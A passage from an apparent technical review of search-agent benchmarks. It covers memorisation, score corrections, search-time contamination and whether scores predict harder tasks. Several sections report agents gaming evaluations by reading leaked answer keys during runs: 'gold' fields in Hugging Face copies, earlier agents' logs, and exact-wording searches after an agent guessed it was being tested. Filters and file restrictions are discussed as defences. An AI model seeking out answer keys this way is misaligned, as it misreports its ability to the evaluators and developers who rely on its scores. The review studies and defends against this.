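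Models still answer fewer questions without searching on MuSiQue than on the other two benchmarks. Fang and colleagues suggest this is because MuSiQue came out later and its steps are more tightly linked. The date can't explain much, because 2WikiMultihopQA is only a year older. The number of steps probably matters more, because a model has to remember every fact, which becomes less likely with each extra step.

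### Knowing the fact or having seen the question

A model can answer a benchmark question without searching if it knows the underlying facts or was trained on the question and its answer. The question doesn't test search in either case, but only a model that knows the facts can also use them to answer a user's differently worded question. *LiveBrowseComp* points out that a benchmark can leak even if no model has trained on it, because broad knowledge of the world is enough to answer its questions. Checking training data for copies of the questions will miss this.

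It is hard to tell from a model's answer whether it remembered the answer or read it in the passages. Fang and colleagues rewrote questions so that they contradicted the originals, left the passages unchanged, and counted how often a model still gave the original answer. On HotpotQA, Claude 3 Haiku did so 40% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 13%. Some of this may be memorisation, but the passages still contained the original answer, so a model that read the question carelessly could make the same mistake.

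Many search agents have trained on questions from a benchmark that later tests them, as Chen and colleagues' agents did with MuSiQue. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) trains agents on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, then tests them on both and on five other datasets. This is a legitimate use of a training split, and for MuSiQue it shouldn't reveal the answers, because the training set shares no single-step questions with the development and test sets. Chen and colleagues also excluded the retrieved passages from the training loss, so their agents were not trained to reproduce them.

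An agent can still learn the benchmark's style, such as question wording and answer length. Testing it on sets it didn't train on gives some idea of how much this matters. Zheng and colleagues trained on four sets and report MuSiQue, Bamboogle and PopQA separately for this reason. The agent that Chen and colleagues trained on MuSiQue beat the best untrained method there by 13.6 points of exact match. It also gained 9.2 points on HotpotQA, 17.6 on Bamboogle and 19.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA, so most of what it learned seems to carry over. But all four sets require very short answers, so an agent that had mainly learned to be brief would also improve on all of them.

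### Measuring what search could add

Liu and colleagues propose two measurements for judging whether a benchmark tests retrieval. One is no-search accuracy. The other is the gain when the model receives exactly the supporting passages, which is roughly the most that perfect retrieval could add. A good benchmark has a low no-search accuracy and a large gain. These are their results for HotpotQA:

| Model | No search (%) | With supporting passages (%) | Gain (points) |
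|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.0 | 83.8 | 33.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.9 | 93.2 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.1 | 81.1 | 50.0 |

On a second multi-hop set, which the paper calls both 2WikiMultihopQA and WikiHop, GPT-5 scored 62.9% without passages and gained only 20.0 points with them. With only 74 questions from HotpotQA and 70 from the other set, each percentage has a margin of error of up to about 12 points. Liu and colleagues didn't test MuSiQue. Ming and colleagues did, and GLM-5.1 scored 37.2% without searching, but they didn't run it with only the supporting passages, so the gain from those passages is unknown.

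No-search accuracy also depends on the prompt. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) found that leakage looked negligible when models were simply told to answer from their own knowledge, because they withhold low-confidence answers. Asking for a best guess revealed far more leakage, up to 67% on a set based on HotpotQA.

A model's score without search also depends on the grader. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter model without search scored 3.8% on MuSiQue by exact match and 10.4% with a model judge. Scores with and without search are therefore comparable only if the same grader is used for both.

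### Taking out what the model knew

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $K$ of the questions, and with search the agent solves a share $R$ of the rest. If search never spoils an answer that the model knew, the agent's score is

$$S = K + (1-K)R \qquad\text{so}\qquad R=\frac{S-K}{1-K}$$

If a model can answer 50% of the questions from memory ($K$), an agent that scores 80% has solved 60% of the rest. Ming and colleagues' MuSiQue results show how much accounting for $K$ can change what a score means. All the systems in the table use GLM-5.1. In the last one, the model rewrites the documents as linked pages, and it can then search them and follow the links.

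| Method | Exact match, $S$ (%) | Unknown questions solved, $R$ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 37.2 | – |
| One BM25 search | 44.2 | 11 |
| One search with an embedding retriever | 50.0 | 20 |
| Repeated searching and reading of linked pages | 63.4 | 42 |

The last system's raw score is less than one and a half times that of a single BM25 search, but its score on the questions the model didn't already know is nearly four times as high. Correcting for what the model already knew can't change the order of the systems, because they share a model and therefore a value of $K$. It also doesn't make a doubtful lead more convincing, because it increases the sampling error by the same factor as the gaps.

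Models can rank differently by total score and by $R$. *LiveBrowseComp* found that on BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of questions without tools and gained 28.5 points with them, for a total of 73.0%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered only 20.4% without tools but gained 49.4 points, for a total of 69.8%. MiniMax has the higher total, but its $R$ is 51%, compared with 62% for DeepSeek. Allowing four tries per question inflates $K$ in particular. A model that would guess the answer one time in ten has a 34% chance of guessing it at least once in four tries.

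*REDSearcher* (2026), which introduces a search agent of the same name, argues that the gain in score from using tools measures search ability better than the final score does. This measure favours its own agent, which had the lowest tool-free score of the systems compared. The gain is a better measure than the final score alone, but it penalises agents that already know more of the answers. If two agents both solve 60% of the questions they can't answer from memory, and one knows 50% of the answers while the other knows 20%, their gains are 30 and 48 points.

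### When search spoils a known answer

The formula assumes that an agent never loses an answer it already had, but the agents in *LiveBrowseComp* did. Six models averaged 26.1% without search and 6.2% when they searched with the supporting documents removed, so they lost at least three-quarters of the answers they had known.

The prompts may explain part of this. The no-search prompt told models to make an educated guess when uncertain, while the search prompt for most models told them to cross-check credible sources. Some agents may therefore have held back guesses they couldn't confirm.

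*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search engine with a model that wrote one document per query and could make it false on purpose. When every document was false, GPT-5 mini still answered 60% of 200 HotpotQA questions correctly. That is about what one might expect from memory alone, so the false documents seem to have had little effect. People who checked a sample noted that some of the falsehoods may have been easy to spot. Rousseau and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses HotpotQA to evaluate search agents should also report a no-search score.

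If search spoils a share $d$ of the known answers, the formula becomes

$$S = K(1-d) + (1-K)R$$

If the score is 80% and $K$ is 50%, increasing $d$ from 0 to 10% raises $R$ from 60% to 70%. Ignoring spoiled answers therefore understates how well the agent searches. Researchers who keep the result for every question do not need the formula, because they can count how often the agent succeeds on questions that its model misses without search.

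Wrong answers from memory also affect $R$. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, put a model's own wrong no-search answer into the conversation before giving it the evidence. A confident wrong answer lowered the accuracy of one model, Nemotron, by 16.1 points, even though the supplied passages contained the correct answer. Two models that answer equally few questions from memory and search equally well can therefore differ in $R$ because one is less likely to correct its mistakes.

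The agents' habit of searching to check a guess is a likely cause of the spoiled answers. *LiveBrowseComp* found that such queries became more common as a search went on, passing 60% in later rounds. When a search returned a supporting document, the four models with reported figures used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

The count of guesses is imperfect, because it includes sensible inferences from the question's clues. But guessing explains why agents did so badly when the confirming documents were missing.

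### Removing the questions that a model knows

The most direct remedy is to drop every question that the model can answer without search. For their training data, Zheng and colleagues asked the untrained model each question ten times and dropped the question if any response contained the reference answer. This filter is so strict that it would remove 65% of the questions that a model guesses right one time in ten, and practically every yes-or-no question. That matters little in training, since 80,000 questions remained, but in a test set such as 2WikiMultihopQA the filter would discard most of the 31.2% of questions with a "yes" or "no" answer.

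Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) used a much looser rule in *Think Big, Search Small*. They started with 4,125 questions from five sets, including MuSiQue, and removed the 256 (6%) that their agent answered without choosing to search. That share is far below the no-search scores above, because agents often search for answers they could give without searching.

Filtering leaves each model with a different set of questions, and researchers have to repeat it for every new model. It also raises the share of faulty questions. If 5% of questions have wrong reference answers, which the model never matches, and the model knows the answers to half of the others, then 9.5% of the questions left after filtering are faulty.

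An easier approach is to tell the model not to use its memory. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* does this in its prompt, with an exception only for basic common sense. But an instruction can't remove facts the model has learned, and the final answer doesn't show whether those facts influenced its search queries.

### Replacing real names with invented ones

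Liu and colleagues' procedure, SeedRG, turns an existing question into a new one about things that no model has read about.

1. A language model draws the question and its passages as graphs, with people, places and other entities as points and relations as lines.
2. It replaces each entity with an unfamiliar one of the same type, such as one composer with another, throughout the question, answer and passages.
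3. It draws the graphs again and discards the new question if their structure has changed.
4. A model tries the new question three times without the passages. If any attempt is right, the procedure starts again with other names.

For example, a question about the nationality of the Hurlingham Reggae Band's lead singer becomes one about the lead singer of Mellow Vibes Harmony. The table shows how the rewriting changed scores on the 74 HotpotQA questions. The last column is the share of originally unknown questions that each model solved with the supporting passages, calculated the same way as $R$ above.

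| Model | No search, before → after (%) | With passages, before → after (%) | Unknown originals solved with passages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.0 → 1.4 | 83.8 → 43.2 | 67.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.9 → 13.5 | 93.2 → 73.0 | 87.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.1 → 4.1 | 81.1 → 51.4 | 72.5 |

The paper's abstract reports that leakage fell by at least 78%, but Claude's no-search score on HotpotQA fell by only 71%. When the model couldn't rely on memory, differences between retrieval methods also became clearer. With GPT-5, four methods scored between 83.8% and 86.5% on the original questions, and between 29.7% and 47.3% on the rewritten ones.

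Models given the passages scored lower on the rewritten questions than on the originals. Some drop is expected, because memory no longer helps. But if rewriting had only removed the help from memory, each model should have done about as well on the new questions as on the originals it couldn't answer from memory, or better if those originals were harder than the rest. All three models scored 14 to 24 points lower than on those originals. Rewriting therefore probably made the questions harder or broke some of them, for instance by removing background knowledge that helps a reader connect two passages.

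Fang and colleagues instead rewrite the evidence to contradict what the model remembers, for example by replacing Dubai with Mars. They changed 61% of the MuSiQue questions and 71% of the HotpotQA questions, and DeepSeek-V3's score on HotpotQA then fell by 30%. This method is effective at stopping models from answering from memory, but a model that rightly doubts a false passage is marked wrong. Both methods also need a private collection of documents, so neither can test an agent on the live web.

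### Asking about recent events

A live-web test can include questions about events after a model's training data ended. But every SimpleQA question had to be answerable by the end of 2023, and the training data of current models almost certainly runs past that date.

*LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions that each depend on at least one fact published within the previous 90 days. It draws events from six regularly updated sources, including databases of films, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities. It excludes famous events, which models can learn quickly through later training, and facts that might still change. Every model tested scored below 2% without search. People using web search solved 31% of the questions, about the same as the 30% solved on BrowseComp.

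This took a lot of work. Annotators researched and wrote each question, other people checked it, and three more tried to solve it. The makers dropped any question that one of the three solved within 30 minutes. Once a model trains on text from after those 90 days, it may be able to answer some of the questions without searching, and the makers have to write new ones.

### Memory as part of the skill

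Some people would count answers from memory in the score. People who use a search agent mostly want a correct answer, and looking up a fact the model already knows, such as which part of the United Kingdom Belfast is in, wastes time and money. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) treats unnecessary searches as a fault because they add cost and bring in irrelevant text. In its tests, search generally raised accuracy on answerable questions but made models worse at declining unanswerable ones. Rousseau and colleagues likewise accept that a model may be showing robustness when it answers correctly despite false documents.

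Knowledge may also make an agent better at searching. Cai and colleagues split the work between a planner that breaks up the question and smaller agents that search for each part. Replacing a 1.7-billion-parameter planner with DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised average exact match from 27.9% to 39.2%, while the same change to the searching agents added only 2.6 points. They argue that planning needs broad knowledge of the world.

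The paper's example suggests that reasoning matters at least as much as knowledge. When asked for an earl's paternal grandmother, the small planner looked up his mother instead of his father, which is a mistake about the meaning of "paternal", not a missing fact. A larger planner can also write remembered facts into its instructions, so some of the 11 points may come from leakage.

How much weight to give answers from memory depends on what the agent is for. The full score is a reasonable guide for someone who asks about well-known people and places. For a company that wants an agent to search its internal documents, $R$ is the better guide, because the model will have memorised almost none of them.

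## Benchmark answers and sources that the agent finds while searching

A model without search can know a benchmark's answers in advance only if its training data contained them, but an agent with live search can also find them during the test. Removing the answers from the training data doesn't prevent this, and neither does writing the questions after the model's training ended, because the answers only have to be online when the agent is tested.

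*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of agents finding benchmark answers while working on BrowseComp. Some opened a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, and read fields labelled "gold" or "reference answer". Others found answers in papers that work through sample questions, in data files on the code-sharing site GitHub, or in published logs of earlier agents' attempts. One adopted a corrected spelling from a GitHub issue titled "Answer of a question in browsecomp may be wrong", but the judge still marked its answer wrong.

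Finding a leaked answer during a run doesn't prove that the leak changed the agent's grade. One agent guessed that its question came from a benchmark, searched for the exact wording, and found a dataset record with the answer, but it had already found the same answer in independent sources.

### The first measurements, including SimpleQA

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) gave the first formal account of the problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They define search-time contamination as search results that contain clues to an answer because the results derive from the benchmark itself. In mid-2025 they ran three of Perplexity's search agents on SimpleQA and on two sets of expert-level questions, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. A short program flagged a question if the URL of any retrieved page contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name.

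On SimpleQA, the program flagged 43 to 52 of the 4,326 questions, depending on the agent, or about 1%, compared with about 3.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. Two of the agents answered every flagged SimpleQA question correctly, about 7 points better than on the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even if leaks raised accuracy by 7 points on 52 questions, they would have added less than 0.1 points to the overall score.

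The check covered only one website, so it could have missed leaks on others. It could also have overcounted, because a page at a matching address may not show the question the agent was working on. When Han and colleagues limited the agents to pages from before SimpleQA's release, scores fell, so the agents may have been using copies posted later on other sites. But the date filter could also have lowered scores by removing ordinary pages updated after the release. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, so the rate depends heavily on the search tool. The 1% is a rough figure for three agents in 2025, and more copies of SimpleQA have probably appeared since.

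Nobody seems to have published a similar count for MuSiQue. Many MuSiQue evaluations search a copy of Wikipedia that is older than the dataset, so the agent can't find the answer key. An agent that searches the live web for a whole MuSiQue question is likely to find a copy of the dataset or a paper about it, because awkward phrases like "the colonial holding in Aruba's continent" probably appear almost nowhere else.

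Trivedi and colleagues also built MuSiQue from older public datasets, so many of its single-step questions are online with their answers. An agent that searches for "At what location did Billy Giles die?" would be using the exact wording of a question in one of those datasets. A filter that matches only the name "MuSiQue" would not catch that dataset.

### Where legitimate retrieval ends

In a milder case, the agent finds the page the question was written from, but not the question or its answer key. Wang and colleagues count this as contamination in their study of medical benchmarks. They tested Valyu Deep Research, an agent that can search the medical research database PubMed, on 100 questions from PubMedQA, a set written from PubMed abstracts. They report contamination on 65 questions in their appendix but give the rate as 78% in the main text.

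For benchmarks based on Wikipedia, finding the source page is largely the intended task. An agent that opens the article on Billy Giles and reads that he died in Belfast has done what the question requires. If this counted as contamination, nearly every properly solved MuSiQue question would be contaminated.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) treats access to information as contamination only if it lets a system reach the score without the ability that the score is meant to measure. In a medical exam meant to test reasoning, a system that finds the source article can use it instead of reasoning. A search benchmark is meant to test whether the agent can find that article, so finding it is not contamination under this definition.

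A workable rule for search agents is to separate pages that would exist with the same content if nobody had built the benchmark, such as a Wikipedia biography, from pages that would not, such as a dataset record, a worked example in a paper or another agent's log. Pang and colleagues make much the same distinction, since their examples all involve information about a question as a test item, such as its stored answer or an earlier graded attempt.

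Collections made from a benchmark's own paragraphs, like the MuSiQue pool that Jeong and colleagues searched, are harder to classify. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026) uses a much smaller pool, made only from the paragraphs supplied with 500 sampled questions. For MuSiQue, that is at most 10,000 paragraphs, and about one in eight supports some question in the sample. The paragraphs are ordinary Wikipedia text with no answers attached, so the agent still has to read and combine them, but the benchmark's makers have already done most of the searching.

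### Three levels of contamination on medical benchmarks

Wang and colleagues sort contamination into three levels and detect each one differently.

| Level | What the agent retrieves | How they detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | Search results that point to the benchmark or to sites that host exam questions | Matching web addresses against a list of patterns |
| Question context | The question's text or its source, without the answer | The longest stretch of text shared with the question, divided by the question's length |
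| Explicit answer | The question together with its stored answer | A model judge, which must find long verbatim passages of the question paired with the answer |

The model judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is fairly reliable. On MedQA, people agreed with about 95% of the leaks it flagged. On part of another dataset, Medbullets, it flagged 83.3% of the leaks that people found and had no false positives, but this result is based on only a handful of cases.

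The address patterns are much cruder. They match everything on GitHub and any address containing "test", so a page about a blood test could count as benchmark metadata. Text matching suits long clinical cases better than SimpleQA's short questions. The award's name makes up about half of the question about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, so an ordinary page about the award would look suspicious.

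They ran most of their tests on Tongyi Deep Research because its full search record is visible. The table shows how often contamination occurred and compares the agent's accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on "clean" questions, where they detected no contamination. HLE-149 is a set of biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

| Benchmark | Questions | Any level (%) | Explicit answer (%) | Accuracy, clean questions (%) | Accuracy, all questions (%) |
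|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5 | 2.7 | 92.8 | 91.3 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 29.8 | 7.7 | 94.2 | 94.9 |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5 | 24.3 | 90.2 | 87.3 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6 | 0.9 | 37.6 | 40.6 |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 48.3 | 2.0 | 20.8 | 24.8 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9 | 3.0 | 74.4 | 76.2 |

Finding an explicit answer had a large effect. On MedQA, the agent held the right answer 8% of the time just before finding one and 90% just after, although Wang and colleagues counted turns without any answer as wrong. Seeing only the question's text did not consistently help, but on four of the five question sets with enough data, an agent that had seen the text was 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely to find the answer at any given later turn as one that had not.

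Gemini Deep Research opened pages with leaked answers for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so a high leakage rate can accompany a small gain when the model already knows the material. Step Deep Research, another commercial agent, opened such pages for 9 questions, and Valyu opened none. The medical question sets aren't much like MuSiQue or SimpleQA, so these leakage rates don't carry over to those benchmarks.

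### Are leaked questions as hard as the others?

Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. This matches the result on HLE-149, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the clean questions. The comparison assumes that the contaminated and clean questions are equally hard.

On HLE-149, the agent answered 24.8% of all questions correctly, compared with 20.8% of the clean ones, a difference of 4 points. It found explicit answers to only three questions and got all three right. If it would otherwise have missed all three, its overall score would have been 22.8%, so these leaks explain at most 2 of the 4 points. The rest comes mainly from questions where the search only returned a suspicious address. The agent answered 16 of the 77 clean questions correctly and 21 of the 72 others, and this difference could easily be due to chance.

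On MedMCQA, the agent found explicit answers to almost a quarter of the questions, yet it scored 2.9 points lower on the full set than on the clean questions. Leaked answers are very unlikely to have lowered its score. The agent probably searched longer on hard questions and so came across more copies of the benchmark, which left the easier questions in the clean group.

Real inflation on MedMCQA could therefore be larger than 4 points. The agent got about 95% of the 507 questions with explicit leaks right, and 84.4% of the questions where only a suspicious address appeared. If it would have scored 84.4% on the 507 without the leaks, the leaks added about 2.5 points to its total. If it would have scored only 72.5%, its accuracy on the whole set with search turned off, the leaks added about 5.4 points.

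Rerunning the same questions with the leaks blocked avoids the assumption. Han and colleagues did this on a small scale, and accuracy on the flagged questions fell by about 15% when they blocked Hugging Face.

### The same questions with and without filters

In October 2026, Pang and colleagues published a larger comparison of this kind, using five open agents on BrowseComp. They counted a run as leaked only if a search or page request was aimed at a benchmark-related site and a model judge found that the returned text closely matched the question. They then measured accuracy with filters on web pages and limits on which local files the agent could read.

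| Agent | Leaked runs (%) | Leaked questions, no filters (%) | Leaked questions, filters (%) | All questions, no filters (%) | All questions, filters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1 | 77.8 | 51.9 | 71.3 | 70.8 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3 | 81.0 | 76.2 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2 | 91.6 | 46.5 | 63.4 | 58.3 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3 | 89.1 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 65.9 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8 | 86.9 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 69.6 |

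For Agents-A1, 112 of every 1,000 questions leaked. It answered about 103 of those correctly without filters and 52 with them. Losing 51 correct answers in 1,000 is a drop of 5.1 points, which is the whole difference between 63.4% and 58.3%:

$$0.112 \times (91.6 - 46.5) \approx 5.1$$

Agents-A1 got about 60% of its other questions right, so the leaked ones were harder for it. The leaked questions were also harder than the rest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and XYZ-Aquila-mini, but easier for Apodex-mini and BigBang-V1. An evaluator can't assume that leaked questions are as hard as the others, or use one standard adjustment to correct for the difference.

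The filters didn't change the order of the five agents, but they did change how Pang and colleagues' own agent, Glasseeker-9B, compares with them. It scored 61.6%, which is below Agents-A1's score without filters and above its score with them. The table gives no leakage rate for Glasseeker-9B, and its score is the same in both columns, so it probably ran only with the filters on. Filters can also remove useful pages, which would make the effect of the leaks look larger than it was.

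The effect can be much smaller in commercial models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a March correction to its results for BrowseComp runs in which several copies of the model worked together. An improved detector found 11 answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got 8 right, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still got 5 of 11 right, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

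Anthropic marked the flagged answers wrong in runs with a single copy of each model. This takes less compute, but the model loses credit for questions it could have answered without the leak.

These results don't apply directly to MuSiQue or SimpleQA. BrowseComp questions require much longer searches than SimpleQA questions, so an agent has more chances to come across a copy of the benchmark and more reason to look for one.

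### Defences and their weaknesses

The most common defence is to block known sites and search terms. Pang and colleagues block dataset pages, code repositories and web addresses that contain benchmark names, and they filter the same terms out of queries and search results. Such lists are never complete, and Anthropic's first detector missed the cases above. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tests whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap reusable tools. It blocked many addresses and still used a model judge to audit all 60 of its runs for leaks.

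A filter on query terms also misses searches that use the question's own words, because those words don't include the benchmark's name. Comparing each retrieved page with the question catches exact copies but can miss paraphrases. Angulo and colleagues reject telling the agent not to look for the answers as a form of control, because the result would then depend on whether the agent complies.

Encrypting the test file keeps its contents out of ordinary search results until someone posts a readable copy. The key also has to be available to anyone who runs the test, so an agent that can run code might find it and decrypt the file. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam require registration for access on Hugging Face, but Han and colleagues found unrestricted copies that other users had uploaded. Some of those users had removed the canary string, a marker that lets developers find the benchmark in their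 training data and remove it. Encryption would come too late for MuSiQue and SimpleQA, since readable copies are already public.

A private test set keeps the questions offline, but Angulo and colleagues point out that this closes only one of five routes by which answers can reach a model, and the protection ends when someone posts the questions. An agent using live search also sends parts of each question to a commercial search engine. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) report signs that agents recall even hidden tests. Other researchers also can't run a private set, which removes much of the reason for using a standard benchmark.

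A fixed corpus, such as the 2018 copy of Wikipedia or the pages in BrowseComp-Plus, is the strongest protection against an agent finding benchmark answers on the web, but it can't show whether the agent tends to look for answer keys there. A corpus gathered from today's web needs cleaning first because it may include copies of the benchmark. An agent that can run code may also find the answer file on the computer where the test runs, so Pang and colleagues restrict access to local files.

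Publishing search logs helps others find leaked benchmark answers, but it can also spread those answers. Han and colleagues recommend releasing complete logs of open agents and put their own on Hugging Face. They also warn that shared logs spread benchmark data, and Pang and colleagues later found agents reading answers in such logs. The main web address of Han and colleagues' dataset doesn't contain a benchmark's name, so their program would not flag it.

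A safer release would list each question's identifier, whether the agent got it right, and the URLs it opened. This would allow a paired comparison of two agents without including the answers. Researchers who need the full text to check for leaks could request it.

Few reports give even basic information about leaks during a run. Angulo and colleagues had two people review 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. In 21 of them, the system could access outside information, but only one of those 21 fully reported whether the system could have found answers that way. The reviewers often disagreed on this item, so the count is approximate. A score from live search should be reported with a list of what the harness blocked, the number of runs that opened a leaked page, and the results of rerunning those questions.

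Commercial agents often hide their search records, but evaluators can still use SimpleQA as a rough check on whether an agent has seen the benchmark's answers. Haas and colleagues corrected some of the reference answers when they made SimpleQA Verified. An agent that keeps giving the old, wrong answers has probably seen the original key, either in training or while searching. It could instead have relied on the same mistaken web pages as the people who wrote the questions, so an evaluator would have to check those pages before drawing a conclusion.

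## What the scores predict about harder search tasks

Developers who compare two agents on MuSiQue or SimpleQA usually want to know which would do better on harder work, such as a search that takes a person hours. Researchers can test whether the scores predict this by running the same agents on these benchmarks and on harder search tasks. They have done so with small agents on MuSiQue, but the evidence for the strongest models is mostly indirect.

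### What the harder tests ask for

FRAMES, the multi-article question set that Alzubi and colleagues used, is the most similar to MuSiQue, but it was designed for systems that retrieve their own documents.

The search part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* has 1,884 questions. About half chain two facts, and others need a comparison or arithmetic across several articles. One requires adding the birth years of three unnamed Olympic boxers. The tasks are still short, with models averaging three to five searches per question. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 83.8% correctly.

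BrowseComp requires much longer searches. People wrote its 1,266 questions so that the answers would be hard to find but easy to check. The answer to one is the year of a deadly event in the former Yugoslavia. The only clues are that a monument to the dead dates from before 1970, stands in one of Bosnia's four largest cities, and is by an artist born in 1928. Each clue fits many monuments, so the agent has to find the one that fits them all. In *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash made a median of 26 tool calls on the BrowseComp questions it answered correctly, while Xiong and Zhang's small agent averaged about nine searches on MuSiQue.

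*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) includes Seal-Hard, a set of 254 questions for which search results conflict or don't help. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and three other models missed 111 of these questions, the subset called Seal-0, in every one of 10 to 15 attempts. Five researchers who had not written the questions tried 50 from Seal-Hard, with free use of Google and 15 minutes for each question, and answered 38.8% correctly on average. Their average rose to 50.4% when they were given five pages, one with the right answer and four misleading. Much of the difficulty is therefore in deciding which page to believe, which MuSiQue and SimpleQA hardly test.

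Many of the 900 tasks in *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) require a complete list, such as every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%. An agent has to decide when the list is complete. It can stop too early and miss items, or keep going and add wrong ones. Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent did best, giving exactly the right list or answer on 66.1% of tasks.

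Models that do well on short-answer questions can do badly on questions that ask for a list. Claude 4.5 Opus beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by 73.2% to 60.0% on the FACTS search questions, but gave exactly right answers on 24.0% of the *DeepSearchQA* tasks, against 25.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models may have had different tools in the two tests, which could explain part of the reversal.

### Eight small agents on MuSiQue and BrowseComp

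The most direct evidence comes from Wan and colleagues, who tested eight agents, all built from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, on ten question sets. These included the 116 cleaned MuSiQue questions, 125 questions each from HotpotQA, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and BrowseComp, and 103 from GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. A run without an answer scored zero.

| Agent | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | HLE | GAIA | BrowseComp |
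|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues' best agent | 81.0 | 92.0 | 17.6 | 49.2 | 6.2 |
| WebSailor | 69.0 | 92.8 | 12.8 | 34.0 | 5.6 |
| Wan and colleagues' base agent | 67.0 | 80.3 | 9.6 | 26.2 | 1.9 |
| ASearcher | 64.9 | 84.8 | 11.4 | 16.9 | 2.6 |
| DeepResearcher | 62.8 | 79.8 | 10.2 | 20.6 | 2.2 |
| Search-R1 | 61.0 | 72.8 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 0.6 |
| R1-Searcher | 51.5 | 62.6 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 0.8 |
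| ZeroSearch | 11.4 | 13.8 | 7.0 | 8.4 | 0.4 |

The rank correlation between MuSiQue and BrowseComp scores is 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. MuSiQue's correlation is also 0.90 with GAIA, and 0.81 with HLE. In this group, agents that did better on MuSiQue usually did better on much harder questions too.

A MuSiQue score predicts very little about how many hard questions an agent will answer. The best agent got 81.0% on MuSiQue and 6.2% on BrowseComp. Errors compound over steps, as they do within MuSiQue. An agent that gets each step right 92% of the time and can't recover from a mistake would correctly answer 78% of three-step questions but only 11% of 26-step ones.

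The BrowseComp scores are also so low that the order depends on very few answers. Each agent made 500 attempts across four runs. ZeroSearch got 2 right, Search-R1 3 and R1-Searcher 4, so one lucky guess could change their order. The agreement is more convincing for groups than for individual agents, since the top two, the middle three and the bottom three are the same on both sets. Among the five agents between WebSailor and ZeroSearch, the correlation drops to 0.6, which five agents in random order would reach about one time in six.

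Some of the low scores may come from the harness. Wan and colleagues allowed their own agents ten turns per question, including the answer turn. One search call can carry several queries, but ten turns is still few for questions that took a much stronger model a median of 26 calls. A harness problem can also strengthen the correlation. If an unfamiliar prompt or result format caused ZeroSearch's low scores, for example, it would have lowered them on every set.

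The correlation doesn't seem to depend on MuSiQue's multi-hop design. HotpotQA predicts the BrowseComp order slightly better, at 0.93, and Natural Questions, where most answers take a single search, does as well as MuSiQue, at 0.90. The agents share a starting model and similar training methods, so all these sets may just measure how well that training went. WebSailor and the best agent from Wan and colleagues lead on BrowseComp, and both trained on harder questions than the usual sets provide. The table can't show whether MuSiQue would predict the order as well for agents built on different models.

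It does show that one set of improvements carried over. Wan and colleagues turned their base agent into their best agent with four changes:

- a model judge replaced token F1 as the training reward
- they used a different reinforcement learning algorithm
- they chose harder and cleaner training questions
- at test time, the agent could continue after an error such as a malformed tool call

The changes together added 14 points on MuSiQue, 23 on GAIA and about 4 on BrowseComp, so a developer who had looked only at MuSiQue would have made the right choice. HotpotQA would have been a poorer guide among the highest-scoring agents, because WebSailor scores level with the best agent there but is 15 points behind on GAIA.

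### What SimpleQA predicts

The closest comparison for SimpleQA with search comes from Alzubi and colleagues, who ran five search systems on both SimpleQA and FRAMES. The two sets of scores have a rank correlation of 0.9, as high as that between MuSiQue and BrowseComp, although the SimpleQA scores are much closer together.

A high SimpleQA score doesn't mean that an agent can handle conflicting pages. Versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with web search scored about 90% on SimpleQA, but Pham and colleagues measured the same two models with ChatGPT's search at 15.0% and 13.4% on Seal-Hard. The comparison is somewhat unfair because both models were used in selecting the hard questions, but OpenAI's o3, which wasn't, still scored only 32.7%. Search can even lower a model's score on such questions. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 22.4% to 11.0% when Pham and colleagues put Google's results into its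 prompt.

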